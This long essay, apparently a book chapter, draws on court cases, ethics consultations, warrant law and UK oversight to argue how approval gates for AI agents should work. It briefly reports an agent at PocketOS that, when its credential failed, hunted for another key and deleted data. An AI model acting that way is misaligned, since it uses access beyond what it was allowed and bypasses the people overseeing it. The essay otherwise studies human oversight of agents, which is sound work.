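In the Court of Protection case *NHS South East London Integrated Care Board v JP & Ors* (2025), JP's partner and children had made it clear that he would have hated to live as he did. Other relatives objected on religious grounds, and the hospital tried to mediate. Mr Justice Hayden held that a disagreement within the family "is a signal to bring the matter to Court". He explained that the hospital consults relatives to learn what the patient would have wanted, so it did not need to make them agree. He also criticised the local NHS body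 that paid for JP's care, which had reviewed that care nearly every year but began the hearing with no view on whether his treatment should continue.

The Court of Protection case *NHS Kent & Medway Integrated Care Board v OQD & Anor* (2026) concerned OQD, who suffered brain damage in an assault in late 2013. The hospital admitted that between 2014 and November 2021 it never considered whether CANH was in his best interests. It opened discussions with his family in the summer of 2022, then paused them because his mother was dying, and waited a few more months so that the family could grieve. Talks resumed in February 2023, but some relatives lived abroad and were hard to bring together. In 2024 the hospital paused again because OQD had infections that staff expected to kill him, but he recovered. A meeting in March 2025 showed that the family did not agree, and the application to the court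 followed ten months later.

Each pause was meant kindly, and most were probably reasonable on their own. But OQD's neurological condition did not change in 12 years, so the reasons for stopping in 2026 had existed for most of that time. In that time he had repeated infections, and episodes of fever, sweating and racing heartbeat that staff treated with opiates. It was uncertain whether he could feel any of it. Mrs Justice Lieven concluded that the hospital had put the family's views ahead of OQD's interests, and decided to send her judgment to the health secretary and the head of NHS England.

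The court caused only a small part of the delay. It heard OQD's case nine weeks after the application, although JP's took eleven months. The Supreme Court's ruling also cannot explain why these cases took so long to reach the court. The older practice of applying in every case was still in place for more than three years of OQD's stay, and nobody applied then. Under both rules, the question of applying arose only after someone had proposed withdrawal.

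All five cases come from one hospital, so the problem may not be typical. The Official Solicitor suspected that it was widespread, and in JP's case cited an estimate of 4,000 to 16,000 people in a vegetative state in nursing homes in England and Wales, far more than the number of court applications. This is weak evidence, because doctors and families who agree no longer need to apply. The hospital's own figures are more useful. After GU's case it identified 70 patients whose treatment needed review, and by early 2025 it had finished consulting on 58. Only seven of those needed a judge, which suggests that the people involved could usually settle the matter themselves once someone raised it.

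### When only one choice needs permission

When one option needs permission and the other does not, the one that needs no permission happens by default whenever the people involved are busy, undecided or reluctant to upset one another. Under both the old rule and the new one, a doctor who wanted to withdraw CANH had to gather opinions, consult the family and perhaps go to court, while a doctor who continued it could leave the existing arrangements in place.

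A good reason to make treatment the default is that doctors can withdraw CANH next month from a patient who is alive today, but they cannot revive one who has died. This option value, which Arrow and Fisher described, justifies a pause while doctors are still learning about the patient's condition, but very little once they have stopped learning. The default can also do irreparable harm, because a patient cannot get back years spent in a state they would have hated.

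The default can also be to stop treatment. The case summary for the UK Supreme Court's *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026) describes Mr Barnor, who was unconscious after a series of strokes and depended on dialysis. When his dialysis line failed in January 2026, his doctors decided not to insert another long-term line. His family thought he was improving and applied to the Court of Protection on 13 February. A judge refused to let the case proceed. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision six days later, and Mr Barnor died on the morning of the hearing.

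The Court of Appeal held that the hospital should have referred the dispute to court without delay. New Law Journal's *Court of Appeal rules on clinical decisions & mental capacity* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that a "clinical decision" to withhold treatment was exempt. Before that ruling, however, it had declined to order interim dialysis, after the trust told it that there was in effect no practical way to restart. A right to a hearing was of little use to Mr Barnor without a way to keep him alive until it took place. The UK Supreme Court is due to hear the trust's appeal in January 2027.

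### What a held request should do

Refusal is a sensible default for most of the actions that companies now hold for approval. Leaving an unused database in place for another week, for example, does little harm.

Treating silence as refusal works badly when the held action would end or prevent a harm. If an agent can rent servers freely but needs permission to shut them down, each unanswered request leaves another server running, and the bill grows. Or a customer may have asked a company to erase their medical details, and the agent's deletion is waiting for approval from a manager who has changed jobs. Requiring approval protects the company against a mistaken deletion, but the customer's details stay exposed until someone replies.

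A company can often reduce the harm from waiting by allowing the agent to take a smaller, reversible step in the meantime. The agent could block access to a customer's file without deleting it, or disconnect a server and keep its disk. Courts use interim orders in a similar way, to limit harm until they decide a dispute. If no such step exists and the loss is imminent, the company needs an emergency rule.

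Delay also affects whether review is worthwhile. In the earlier example of a deletion with a 48-hour undo, review prevented an expected loss of $250 and cost $40. Suppose that $10 of this pays for the reviewer's time and each hour of waiting costs $5. A six-hour wait then brings the total to $40. After a 48-hour wait, review costs $250, as much as the loss it prevents. A company that counts only reviewers' time will underestimate the cost of its approval gates.

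Each request therefore needs a time limit, and the program needs an instruction for what to do when the limit passes. It could refuse the action, carry it out, or send the request to someone else. Carrying it out treats silence as consent, although the owner may never have seen the message. Under Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, a deletion goes ahead unless someone cancels it. The delay is valuable as a second chance to catch a mistake, but nobody should record an uncancelled deletion as approved.

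In JP's case the Court of Protection endorsed treating a relative's silence as a lack of agreement, which meant the hospital should have gone to court. An agent's program can likewise treat silence as a lack of permission and pass an unanswered request to a deputy, then to someone more senior. It should also record "no answer" separately from "refused". The agent should drop the plan after a refusal, because the person may have seen a danger. When there is no answer, whoever picks up the request next should know that nobody has considered it.

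Someone has to be responsible for chasing the answer. GU's brother chased it because he cared about GU, while neither the hospital nor the NHS body that paid for the care pursued the matter. An agent's request may have nobody to chase it. The agent loses nothing by waiting, the user may have moved on to other work, and the people whom the delay harms may not know that the request exists. A company should name a person to chase each type of request and have the program send reminders. If reviewers can postpone a request, the program should count its age from the day the agent first made it. Otherwise short, reasonable postponements can add up to a very long delay, as happened to OQD.

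Agents can also ask for permission earlier. In JP's case the Official Solicitor proposed that hospitals apply to court early and collect the specialist's report while the case was pending. Mr Justice Hayden found the idea attractive, but thought a timely application could include that report from the start. His approach suits an agent that knows on Monday that it will need to delete a database on Thursday. It can check that the database is unused, send the request with that evidence, and do other work while it waits.

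When an agent asks for permission matters most if the task is dangerous to leave half finished. For example, an agent moving a car rental company's bookings to a new system copies the records, switches off the old system, switches on the new one and finally deletes the old copy. It can safely wait before the deletion, because customers are already using the new system. If it has to wait after switching off the old system but before switching on the new one, nobody can book a car until the reviewer replies. The agent should ask before it switches off the old system, and a single approval should cover both steps. It also needs a tested way to switch the old system back on, in case the new one fails while the reviewer is unavailable.

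## Advice or binding permission: the hospital ethics consultation

A hospital ethics consultation, unlike a court ruling, is usually only advisory. Bell, Salis and colleagues (2022) note in *Clinical ethics consultations* that the rate of consultations in US hospitals has risen by 94% since 2000.

### How a consultation runs

Suppose a woman of 80 has spent two weeks on a ventilator after a stroke. Her doctor thinks she will not recover, her daughter wants everything done, and a night nurse worries that the treatment is hurting her. In many hospitals, any of the three could call the ethics service. At the University of California San Diego, staff can page a consultant at any hour, even without the consent of the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests* (Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues, 2021) reports that five consultants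 there handle about 115 cases a year.

The consultant first decides whether the request raises an ethical question. A complaint about slow laboratory results, for example, would go elsewhere. *Do we understand the intervention?* (Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues, 2019) includes this step in its general model of a consultation. The consultant then invites the people concerned to a structured discussion, which starts with an account of the case and ends with a conclusion or recommendation.

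Before advising, the consultant gathers facts. According to a summary by AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, consultants in the largest trial of the service covered at least the medical facts, the patient's wishes (known or inferred), quality of life and any other important circumstances. They also drew on hospital policy, published ethical guidance and the law. In the stroke case, the consultant would ask a neurologist how likely recovery is, and ask the daughter what her mother used to say about living with a severe disability.

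If the parties still disagree, the consultant sets out the morally acceptable options and looks for one that everyone can accept. For example, the doctor and daughter might agree to continue the ventilator for another week and decide in advance what would count as improvement. If they can't agree, the consultant records the disagreement and may suggest a second medical opinion, a meeting of the full ethics committee or an application to court.

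The recommendation does not bind the doctor or the family, even where the consultation is compulsory. One hospital in Taiwan has required a consultation before every withdrawal of life support since 2013. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* that the consultants have no legal authority to override the relative who decides for the patient, unless the decision clearly violates legal or ethical standards.

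Advice can still influence doctors, because they may later have to explain why they ignored a written recommendation. In San Diego, 93% of the physicians who answered believed that the medical team had acted on the consultant's advice, compared with 73% of the nurses. The two groups may have had different cases in mind. But one nurse's comment that ethics is "powerless in the face of powerful surgeons" suggests that the advice did not always seem to have much influence.

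### When the committee's finding has legal force

Texas gives a hospital committee more power in one kind of dispute, where a doctor refuses life-sustaining treatment that the patient's family or written instructions request. The Texas Advance Directives Act sets out the procedure, which House Bill 3162 limited in 2023 to patients who cannot make decisions or communicate.

The hospital must give the family at least seven days' notice of the committee's meeting, up from 48 hours. Treatment continues during the review, and the attending physician may not sit on the committee. Close relatives can attend with up to four other people, such as a lawyer or another doctor, and can argue for the treatment. The family and the treating staff then leave while the committee deliberates.

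The committee considers, for example, whether the treatment would prolong dying, cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, or go against the patient's documented wishes. It is not allowed to judge the patient's quality of life, although ordinary consultations routinely discuss it.

If the committee agrees with the doctor, the family receives written reasons and the hospital tries to transfer the patient to someone willing to provide the treatment. The doctor and hospital must keep providing it through the 25th calendar day after a formal notice. Before 2023 the period was ten days. Pain relief must continue after that, and so must tube feeding, with some exceptions. If another hospital is more likely to accept the patient after an operation to insert a breathing or feeding tube, the doctor must normally perform it, and the 25 days begin only afterwards.

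The family can ask a court for more time, but the judge may grant it only if the evidence shows, on the balance of probabilities, a reasonable expectation of finding a willing doctor or hospital. The judge does not reconsider whether the committee was right. The waiting period therefore gives much less protection to a patient whom every hospital refuses than to one who can transfer.

Hospitals seem to use this procedure very rarely. They have had to report cases to the state since September 2023, and Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records none for the rest of that year. This is weak evidence, because hospitals have up to 180 days to report a case. But a blog post on medical futility, *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026), notes that later reports also show hospitals almost never using it.

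The post offers four possible explanations. Hospitals may be settling disputes informally, or failing to report them. Doctors may be giving in because the procedure is cumbersome and brings bad publicity. Or families may be giving in because they know the hospital can win in the end. If the last explanation is right, the committee affects many disputes it never hears, and a count of its cases would greatly understate its influence.

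### What the trials found

Several randomised trials have compared ethics consultation with usual care. The largest, by Schneiderman and colleagues in 2003, enrolled 551 patients in intensive care units at seven US hospitals. Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* describes how nurses on their rounds looked for patients whose treatment was causing, or would soon cause, a conflict over values. A computer then assigned each patient to either an offer of consultation or usual care.

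*Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of 384 patients who had been in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital for at least five days. Without waiting for a conflict, an ethicist reviewed every case in the intervention group for open or hidden disputes. Schneiderman was also one of the researchers on this trial.

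Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, studied 62 patients in three surgical ICUs at a hospital in Taiwan. A doctor or nurse had already requested a consultation for each patient, and random assignment determined who received one.

| | Schneiderman, 2003 | Andereck and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to the consultation | Conflict, present or expected | Five days in intensive care | Request by doctor or nurse |
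| Patients, consultation v usual care | 278 v 273 | 174 v 210 | 33 v 29 |
| Died in hospital | 63% v 58% | 32% v 25% | 79% v 72% |
| Days in intensive care | 6.4 v 7.9, among those who died | 11 v 11, among those who died | 17 v 30, median for all patients |

Among patients who died in the 2003 trial, those in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days in hospital, 1.4 fewer in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator, and all three differences were statistically significant. Only 211 of the 278 patients offered a consultation received one, while 77 of the 273 in the other group received one anyway. This kind of mixing usually makes a real difference look smaller, so it is not a strong reason to dismiss the result.

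The San Francisco trial found no benefit on any of its measures. Among patients who died, the average hospital stay was 23 days with the ethicist and 21 without, and costs were almost the same, at about $167,000 and $165,000. Patients and staff did not rate the quality of care any higher. An older study of automatic consultation had reported better communication and shorter stays. But *Ethics Consults* (Rubenfeld, 1998) explains that this study compared patients with others treated earlier, so other changes in the hospital could have caused the improvement.

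One plausible reason for the different results is that many of the San Francisco patients had no dispute to resolve. The 2003 trial chose patients because conflict was imminent, while the San Francisco trial chose them after five days in intensive care, which is only a rough sign of conflict. The San Francisco trial also included 108 deaths, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

In the Taiwanese trial, 85% of patients in the consultation group reached a consensus about the goal of care, against 24% in the other group. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the researchers defined consensus differently in the two groups. In the consultation group, it was enough that someone followed one of the consultant's options, while in the other group the family and staff had to agree. A case in which the doctor followed the consultant's advice over a son's objection could therefore count as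 consensus only in the consultation group.

The median hospital stay also differed, at 25 days against 70, but the stay after the conflict began was 7 days against 21. Much of the gap therefore seems to have arisen before there was a conflict to consult about.

### What the reviews conclude

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked for controlled studies of ethics consultation published up to September 2018 and found four randomised trials with 1,165 patients. Cochrane's *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?* concludes that it is still uncertain whether these services work. None of the trials directly measured the outcomes the reviewers were looking for: whether consultation made decisions less difficult, reduced staff distress, involved patients more or improved patients' quality of life.

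An umbrella review, *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, sounds more confident, rating the evidence that ethics consultation shortens intensive care by about 1.2 days as moderate to high. The two verdicts are compatible because there can be fairly good evidence about length of stay but almost no evidence about whether people decided well.

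Broader studies found similar results. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 trials of ways to help families and doctors decide together, including the 2003 and San Francisco trials. Intensive care stays were slightly shorter among patients who died, but did not differ across all patients, and the quality of decisions did not improve. An earlier meta-analysis, *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults*, also found shorter stays only among patients who died, by about two days.

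Most other research measures whether users were satisfied. In the 2003 trial, 87% of the doctors, nurses and patients or relatives interviewed found the consultation helpful. But people's satisfaction depends partly on whether they got their way. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* (Crico, Sanchini and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 29 studies and found no standard measure of success. Researchers had asked patients and families to take part in only 10% of the studies.

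### Why shorter treatment is a doubtful measure

Ventilator days could fall by the same amount whether a consultation helped a family recognise what the patient would have wanted or wore them down until they agreed to stop treatment. The 2003 researchers reported that relatives did not feel coerced, which is some reassurance, but they did not check whether the decisions matched the patients' wishes.

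Counting only the patients who died can also bias the comparison. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the patients who later die in each group may not be, especially if consultation affects who dies or when. Stopping a ventilator sooner also usually brings death sooner, so a shorter stay partly reflects that doctors stopped earlier.

The figures for deaths are less reassuring than "no significant difference" suggests. In all three trials, a somewhat larger share of the consultation group died. This could be chance, and the 2026 analysis of ten pooled trials found no significant effect on deaths. But the 2003 trial's results are compatible with anything from about 3 percentage points fewer deaths with consultation to 13 more. More deaths would not necessarily mean worse care if the patients had not wanted the treatment.

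A better test would compare each decision with what the patient wanted, but many patients leave little evidence of this, which makes the comparison difficult. Among the 1,150 patients in the Taiwanese hospital with compulsory consultation, fewer than 5% had written an advance directive, and only about a fifth had expressed any wishes about end-of-life care.

### People who never call

A consultation on request helps only if someone requests it. Cederquist and colleagues sent a survey to about 3,800 doctors, nurses and other clinicians in San Diego. In each group, at least 85% of respondents had faced an ethical dilemma, but only 51% of the doctors and 35% of the nurses had ever requested a consultation. At most about one in ten clinicians replied, so these percentages may not be typical.

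Of the physicians who had never called the ethics consultation service, 41% said they had never felt the need for help. Of the nurses who had never called, 31% said they did not know how to contact the service, and about 17% thought the attending physician would not agree to a consultation, compared with 3% of the physicians. The nurses did not need the physician's agreement, but having the right to call was not enough to make them feel free to do so.

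Relatives request consultations even less often. In a survey of intensive care for newborns, *Utilization and Evaluation of Ethics Consultation Services in Neonatal Intensive Care*, staff gave 266 answers about who had started recent consultations, and two of those answers named parents.

Encouragement can help nurses to request ethics consultations. Nurses made 37 of the 62 requests in the randomised Taiwanese trial, where the intensive care units had urged them to ask. Doctors made only 3 of the 16 requests about disagreements within the medical team. A doctor who leads the team may not notice that a nurse disagrees, or may not see it as a problem, so it is useful to let the nurse request a consultation.

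With automatic triggers, nobody has to ask for a consultation. At the Taiwanese hospital where consultation is compulsory, the average time from intensive care admission to consultation fell from about 17 days to between 12 and 14 over the years studied. Among neurological patients, the share of cases with a conflict between family and staff fell from 59% to 40%. Lin and colleagues credit the policy, but they had no comparison group. The number of consultations also rose each year, and if a larger share of the later cases were easy, the share with a conflict would have fallen anyway.

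This hospital's rule applies only when someone asks to stop treatment. It would not have helped OQD, who was tube-fed in London for years before anyone formally considered whether it was right for him. A time-based rule, such as the five-day rule in San Francisco, would have covered him. The San Francisco trial's null result is a good reason not to expect such a rule to shorten treatment, but the trial did not test whether periodic review finds patients everyone has stopped thinking about.

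### Asking a question instead of requesting a signature

A consultation starts while people are still working out what to do, whereas a person who receives an approval prompt can accept or refuse what an agent has already decided to do. In the database example, the agent could write, "No program has read this database for 90 days. Does anyone use it for quarterly or annual reports?" An engineer who remembers the annual audit can answer in a few seconds. The same engineer might well approve a bare request to delete an unused database, because nothing in it would remind them of the audit.

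This kind of question is valuable because the person knows the answer and the agent doesn't. It could also have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, where the agent's login credential did not work and it looked for another key instead of asking for the right one.

The weakness is that the agent chooses the question. An ethics consultant reads the notes and talks to the nurse, but an engineer may see only what the agent has written. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), on software written by agents, mentions the possible remedy of showing the person counterexamples and getting their independent judgment before revealing the agent's recommendation. The engineer would then see a list of everything that had ever used the database before learning that the agent wanted to delete it.

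Some designs already distinguish questions from notices. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes Thea, a robot control system with one tool for asking the user a question and waiting for the answer, and another for sending a notice without waiting. Thea would ask before touching something personal, but only send a notice when it starts a long task. It also stores settled answers so that it does not ask the same question twice.

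### Whether agents ask at the right time

Agents sometimes ask even when no rule requires it. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that, on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users. Anthropic attributes the increase to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when they see a problem.

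*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, describes one such interruption. A user asked an agent to update a project's README, the file that introduces it to readers, but the agent started running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Relying on the agent to ask a question would not have helped much, because it apparently did not know it had misunderstood.

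Counts of questions and interruptions have the same weakness as counts of days in intensive care. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Together, these changes are encouraging, but fewer interventions alone could mean either that the agent needed less help or that people had stopped watching.

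A controlled test can check whether an agent asks when it needs to. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes information that an agent needs for a task and provides a tool for asking a person. With full information, leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to judge for themselves when to ask, they solved only 4–24%. Without the tool they solved almost none, so the tasks did require asking. The drop from full information shows a large failure of judgment, though models released since April 2026 may do better.

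The benchmark also penalises unnecessary questions, since using an agent that asks 50 questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Training a smaller model to ask good questions improved its judgment about when to seek help, so companies can probably reduce the problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) looks for two similar errors in coding agents that meet an obstacle. Some agents keep trying after they have enough evidence that they can't succeed, and others hand over a problem they could have solved.

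### Who or what may start an escalation

Because agents miss some of the moments when they should ask, a company also needs triggers that do not depend on the agent's judgment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a typical rule, under which an agent escalates if

p(success) < τ, or the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or cost > B.

Here p(success) is the estimated chance that the action will succeed, τ is the lowest acceptable chance, and B is the amount the agent may spend alone. If the agent supplies the estimate, an agent that is confident and wrong will pass the first test. The other two tests can work without the agent's opinion, as the compulsory consultation in Taiwan does.

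All three conditions apply to an action that the agent proposes, so the rule does not cover harm from leaving things as they are. For example, an agent might renew an unneeded server every month for a year, each time at a trivial cost. A company can also have someone check every continuing arrangement at set intervals, such as once a quarter. Given the null result in San Francisco, this first check should be brief, with a full review only if it finds a problem.

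People and programs other than the agent should also be able to raise a question. If a coordinating agent divides a task among several worker agents, a worker that finds a customer's name in a supposedly empty database should be able to contact a person without the coordinator's approval. Otherwise it is like a nurse who thinks the attending physician has to agree before she can request an ethics consultation. Customers also need a way to object, and the company should tell them about it.

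More triggers mean more questions for the same few people. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person supervising several agents. An agent that finds the answer in old orders or test files leaves that person with more attention for the others, so whether it should ask depends partly on what the other agents need. The paper mentions that OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short. That is reasonable for a booking query but would be dangerous for an irreversible act, because a mistaken deletion is just as harmful on a busy day.

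### When advice is enough

Advice suits a decision that depends on judgment, where the person deciding is accountable and most mistakes can be fixed. An engineer choosing between two designs for a booking page might want a colleague's opinion, or a second AI model's, without giving either a veto. The engineer may know something the adviser doesn't, and can change the page next week if the design works badly.

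A doctor who ignores an ethics consultant's advice remains responsible for the patient and may have to defend the choice. An agent has nothing comparable at stake, so when a person refuses to approve an irreversible act, the surrounding program has to block it. The agent can still reply with new evidence, but the act can't go ahead unless that person changes the answer.

A company can also combine a binding decision with time for the people affected to protect themselves, as Texas does. Suppose an agent proposes to delete the accounts of customers who have not logged in for two years. If a manager approved the plan, the company could write to each customer and wait 25 days so that they could download their records or move them to another provider. Unlike the Texas procedure, this one should also let customers argue that the decision was wrong, because a customer with nowhere to move the records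 may still have a good reason to keep them.

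## Who gives permission, and how independent they are

The Texas rule keeps the attending physician off the committee that reviews a plan to stop treatment, but the committee still belongs to the hospital where that physician works. A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others. A fully independent reviewer gains nothing by approving or refusing the request, does not work under the applicant, and is chosen without the applicant's input. They also have some information that did not come from the applicant, and they know enough to understand it.

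### The neutral magistrate

American courts worked out most of these requirements in disputes about warrants. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), police officers in Seattle smelled burning opium outside a hotel room, went in without a warrant and found the drug. The Supreme Court accepted that a magistrate might have issued a warrant on that evidence, but overturned the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the decision to search belonged to a neutral magistrate and not to an officer engaged in "the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". This objection applies even to an honest officer, because someone who wants to make an arrest will tend to read doubtful evidence as justifying it.

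A reviewer with a judge's title can have the same problem. In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the state's attorney general was in charge of a murder investigation and later led the prosecution. He also signed the warrant to search the suspect's car, which he could do because state law let him act as a justice of the peace. New Hampshire argued that the evidence would have persuaded any magistrate, but the court held the warrant invalid. Del Carmen and Walker, in *Searches—In General*, conclude from the case that a warrant is valid only if a neutral and detached magistrate issued it.

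Even a very small financial stake can matter. In the US Supreme Court case *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), a justice of the peace received $5 for each search warrant he issued and nothing for one he refused. He had no salary, and had issued about 10,000 arrest and search warrants since January 1973. When a lawyer asked whether the $5 entered his mind while he considered an application, he said it did and called this "only human nature."

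Georgia's highest court had thought the fee too small to matter, but the US Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the arrangement would offer "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge", not whether the fee had changed the decision about Connally's house. This is sensible, because it is easy to see which answer the reviewer is paid for but impossible to prove what determined one decision out of 10,000.

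The court relied on two earlier cases about village mayors in Ohio who also acted as judges. One mayor received $12 in fees and costs when he convicted a defendant. The other gained nothing personally, but fines and fees from his court supplied much of the village's income, and the court held that this also disqualified him. It added that the chance of a fresh trial before another judge did not make this acceptable, because the defendant was entitled to a neutral judge at the first trial. This reasoning applies even more strongly to an irreversible act, which a later review cannot undo.

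The courts have been less demanding about expertise. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed court clerks who were not lawyers to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. The clerks worked within the judicial branch, under judges' supervision, and were capable of deciding whether someone had probably broken an ordinance. Competence depends on the question, so a clerk who can judge a complaint about public drunkenness might not be able to judge a complicated fraud case.

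A reviewer can also start out neutral and then join the applicant's side. In *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), a town justice watched two films that an investigator had bought from an adult bookshop, decided they were obscene, and signed a warrant that left most of the list of items blank. He then went to the shop with the police and prosecutors and spent nearly six hours looking through the stock and deciding what they should take. The police filled in the list afterwards. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he had become a member of the search party, if not its leader. It usually helps for a reviewer to see the evidence first hand, but he saw it as part of the police operation, surrounded by people who wanted to seize things.

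The remaining danger is that the applicant chooses the reviewer. Suppose a town has three magistrates, two strict and one lenient, and detectives may go to whichever they like. They will soon take their weaker cases to the lenient one, whose standard will then decide those cases, even though all three magistrates might be honest and competent. Judge shopping, as this is known, is hard to detect from refusals, because the strict magistrates never see the applications they would have refused. A better sign is that one magistrate receives far more applications than the others. If that magistrate also earned a fee for each warrant, granting one would bring in a fee immediately and more fees when the officers returned with other applications.

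### Two decisions for one warrant

The United Kingdom requires two people to agree before the state uses some of its most intrusive powers, such as intercepting phone calls or hacking into a suspect's computer. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister first decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate. For police hacking, a chief officer usually makes this decision. Except in urgent cases, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve the warrant before it takes effect, a system usually called the double lock.

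The Act requires the commissioner to review the minister's conclusions about necessity and proportionality, using the principles a court would apply on judicial review. In judicial review, a judge asks whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, and does not simply substitute their own preferred decision. Where the decision interferes with a right such as privacy, the judge also closely examines whether the interference is proportionate. The Act also requires commissioners to take enough care to meet its duties on privacy. Critics of the bill wanted judges to make the decision themselves, because a review of someone else's reasons can be too deferential. The argument for the present rule is that an elected minister should answer to Parliament for decisions about national security.

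A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister or police chief can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to decide, unless the Investigatory Powers Commissioner made the refusal. This gives the applicant a second chance without letting them try one judge after another.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 13 refusals in 2024. The table shows which powers they involved and includes one power with no refusals.

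| Type of application, 2024 | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking a target's equipment | 3,036 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as a bug in a home | 515 | 0 |
| Holding large sets of personal data | 159 | 1 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |

Commissioners refused about one in 680 of the applications for targeted interception and hacking. They refused more often, about one in 50, when applications involved confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients, though three refusals are too few to support much of a conclusion. Across all the powers, they asked for clarification in another 93 cases, and they approved most of these after the applicant supplied the missing information or revised the request. The refusals therefore understate the commissioners' influence. Officials may also drop their weakest applications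 before sending them because they know a judge will read them.

Even a judge with complete security of office is a weak check if the government can decide what the judge reads. The report also records that in 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to let the Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, see certain documents, the first time any public authority had done this. Leveson challenged the refusal and obtained the documents in September 2024.

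The other fact is that the Home Secretary, who decides on many warrants, also sets the office's budget. The allocation for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025), Leveson called the combination of growing volume and constrained resources "a persistent concern". A reviewer with less time for each request is easier to satisfy, though there is no sign that the Home Office cut the budget to weaken the office.

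The office tries to make up for what its judges do not know. Commissioners can consult its lawyers, inspectors and a panel of technology experts before they decide. The inspectors also visit the public bodies that use these powers, so the office learns what happened after earlier permissions. In its report for 2025, published in October 2026, the office said that the signals intelligence agency GCHQ had lost track of thousands of memory sticks, discs and drives, some of which may hold data obtained under the Act (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says*). A commissioner who knows this has good reason to ask harder questions about how GCHQ will store the next set of data, and GCHQ would be unlikely to mention the problem in its own application.

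### A judge or a panel of experts

Parliament recently debated at length whether a judge is the right person to review an irreversible decision. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill would have let adults in England and Wales end their lives with medical help if they had less than six months to live. The version that the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater introduced in 2024 required two doctors to assess each request and then a High Court judge to approve it. In early 2025 the committee examining the bill replaced the judge with a panel of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker.

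Supporters of the panel argued that the important questions were mainly whether a patient was depressed, misunderstood the prognosis or felt pressure from relatives. Psychiatrists and social workers assess this throughout their careers, while most judges do not. The patient would have to satisfy all three panel members. Supporters also worried about delays in court. Formby and colleagues estimated that when doctors and relatives agreed to stop tube feeding, a court application took about nine months, which is longer than the panel's patients were expected to live.

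Opponents replied that MPs had first backed the bill when it provided for a High Court judge, which many of them saw as its strongest safeguard. A judge can compel witnesses to attend and has an authority that a new panel would have lacked. In May 2025 the Royal College of Psychiatrists announced that it could not support the bill as it stood, partly because there were too few psychiatrists to do the work. It also questioned what a psychiatrist on the panel was supposed to do.

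The panel looks better on competence, and the judge on authority and distance. But this argument tended to obscure a gap in both versions of the bill, which gave nobody the job of looking for reasons to refuse. In the tube-feeding cases, the Official Solicitor represented the patient and commissioned a separate medical opinion. Under the bill, the reviewer would usually have heard from a patient who wanted to die and from doctors who had already found the patient eligible. Panel members would also have volunteered for the role, and people who object to assisted dying in principle seldom volunteer. That need not make them careless, but their views would have varied less than those of judges, who are assigned their cases.

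Neither arrangement became law. MPs passed the version with the panel in June 2025, and it then went to the House of Lords. Bevan Brittan (2026), a law firm, reports that members there proposed more than 1,200 amendments and had debated only about half of them after 13 of the 14 days set aside. Supporters of the bill blamed deliberate obstruction, while others thought the amendments reflected real problems with the safeguards. The bill ran out of time in April 2026.

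Another Labour MP, Lauren Edwards, introduced a new bill in June. *UK End of Life Bill* (Nugent, 2026), a piece by a campaigner for assisted dying, says that two doctors would assess the patient at least seven days apart, and a review panel, kept from the earlier bill, could then issue a certificate. *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons* (Bone, 2026) reports that MPs voted the bill down on 11 September 2026 at second reading, their first debate on a bill's general principle. The health law professor Alexandra Mullock still thinks the debate is far from over (Mullock, 2026, *Assisted dying’s journey through Parliament comes to a halt*).

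### Who could review an agent

Software companies have at least four candidates for reviewing an agent's request. The table compares them on each part of independence, using the example of an agent's request to delete a database it has judged to be unused.

| Reviewer | Gains if the act goes ahead? | Works under the applicant? | Has separate information? | Understands the request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
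| User who set the task | Yes | Is in effect the applicant | Knows the purpose, may not know the database | Usually |
| Colleague | Often, if on the same team | Sometimes | May know who else uses the data | Usually |
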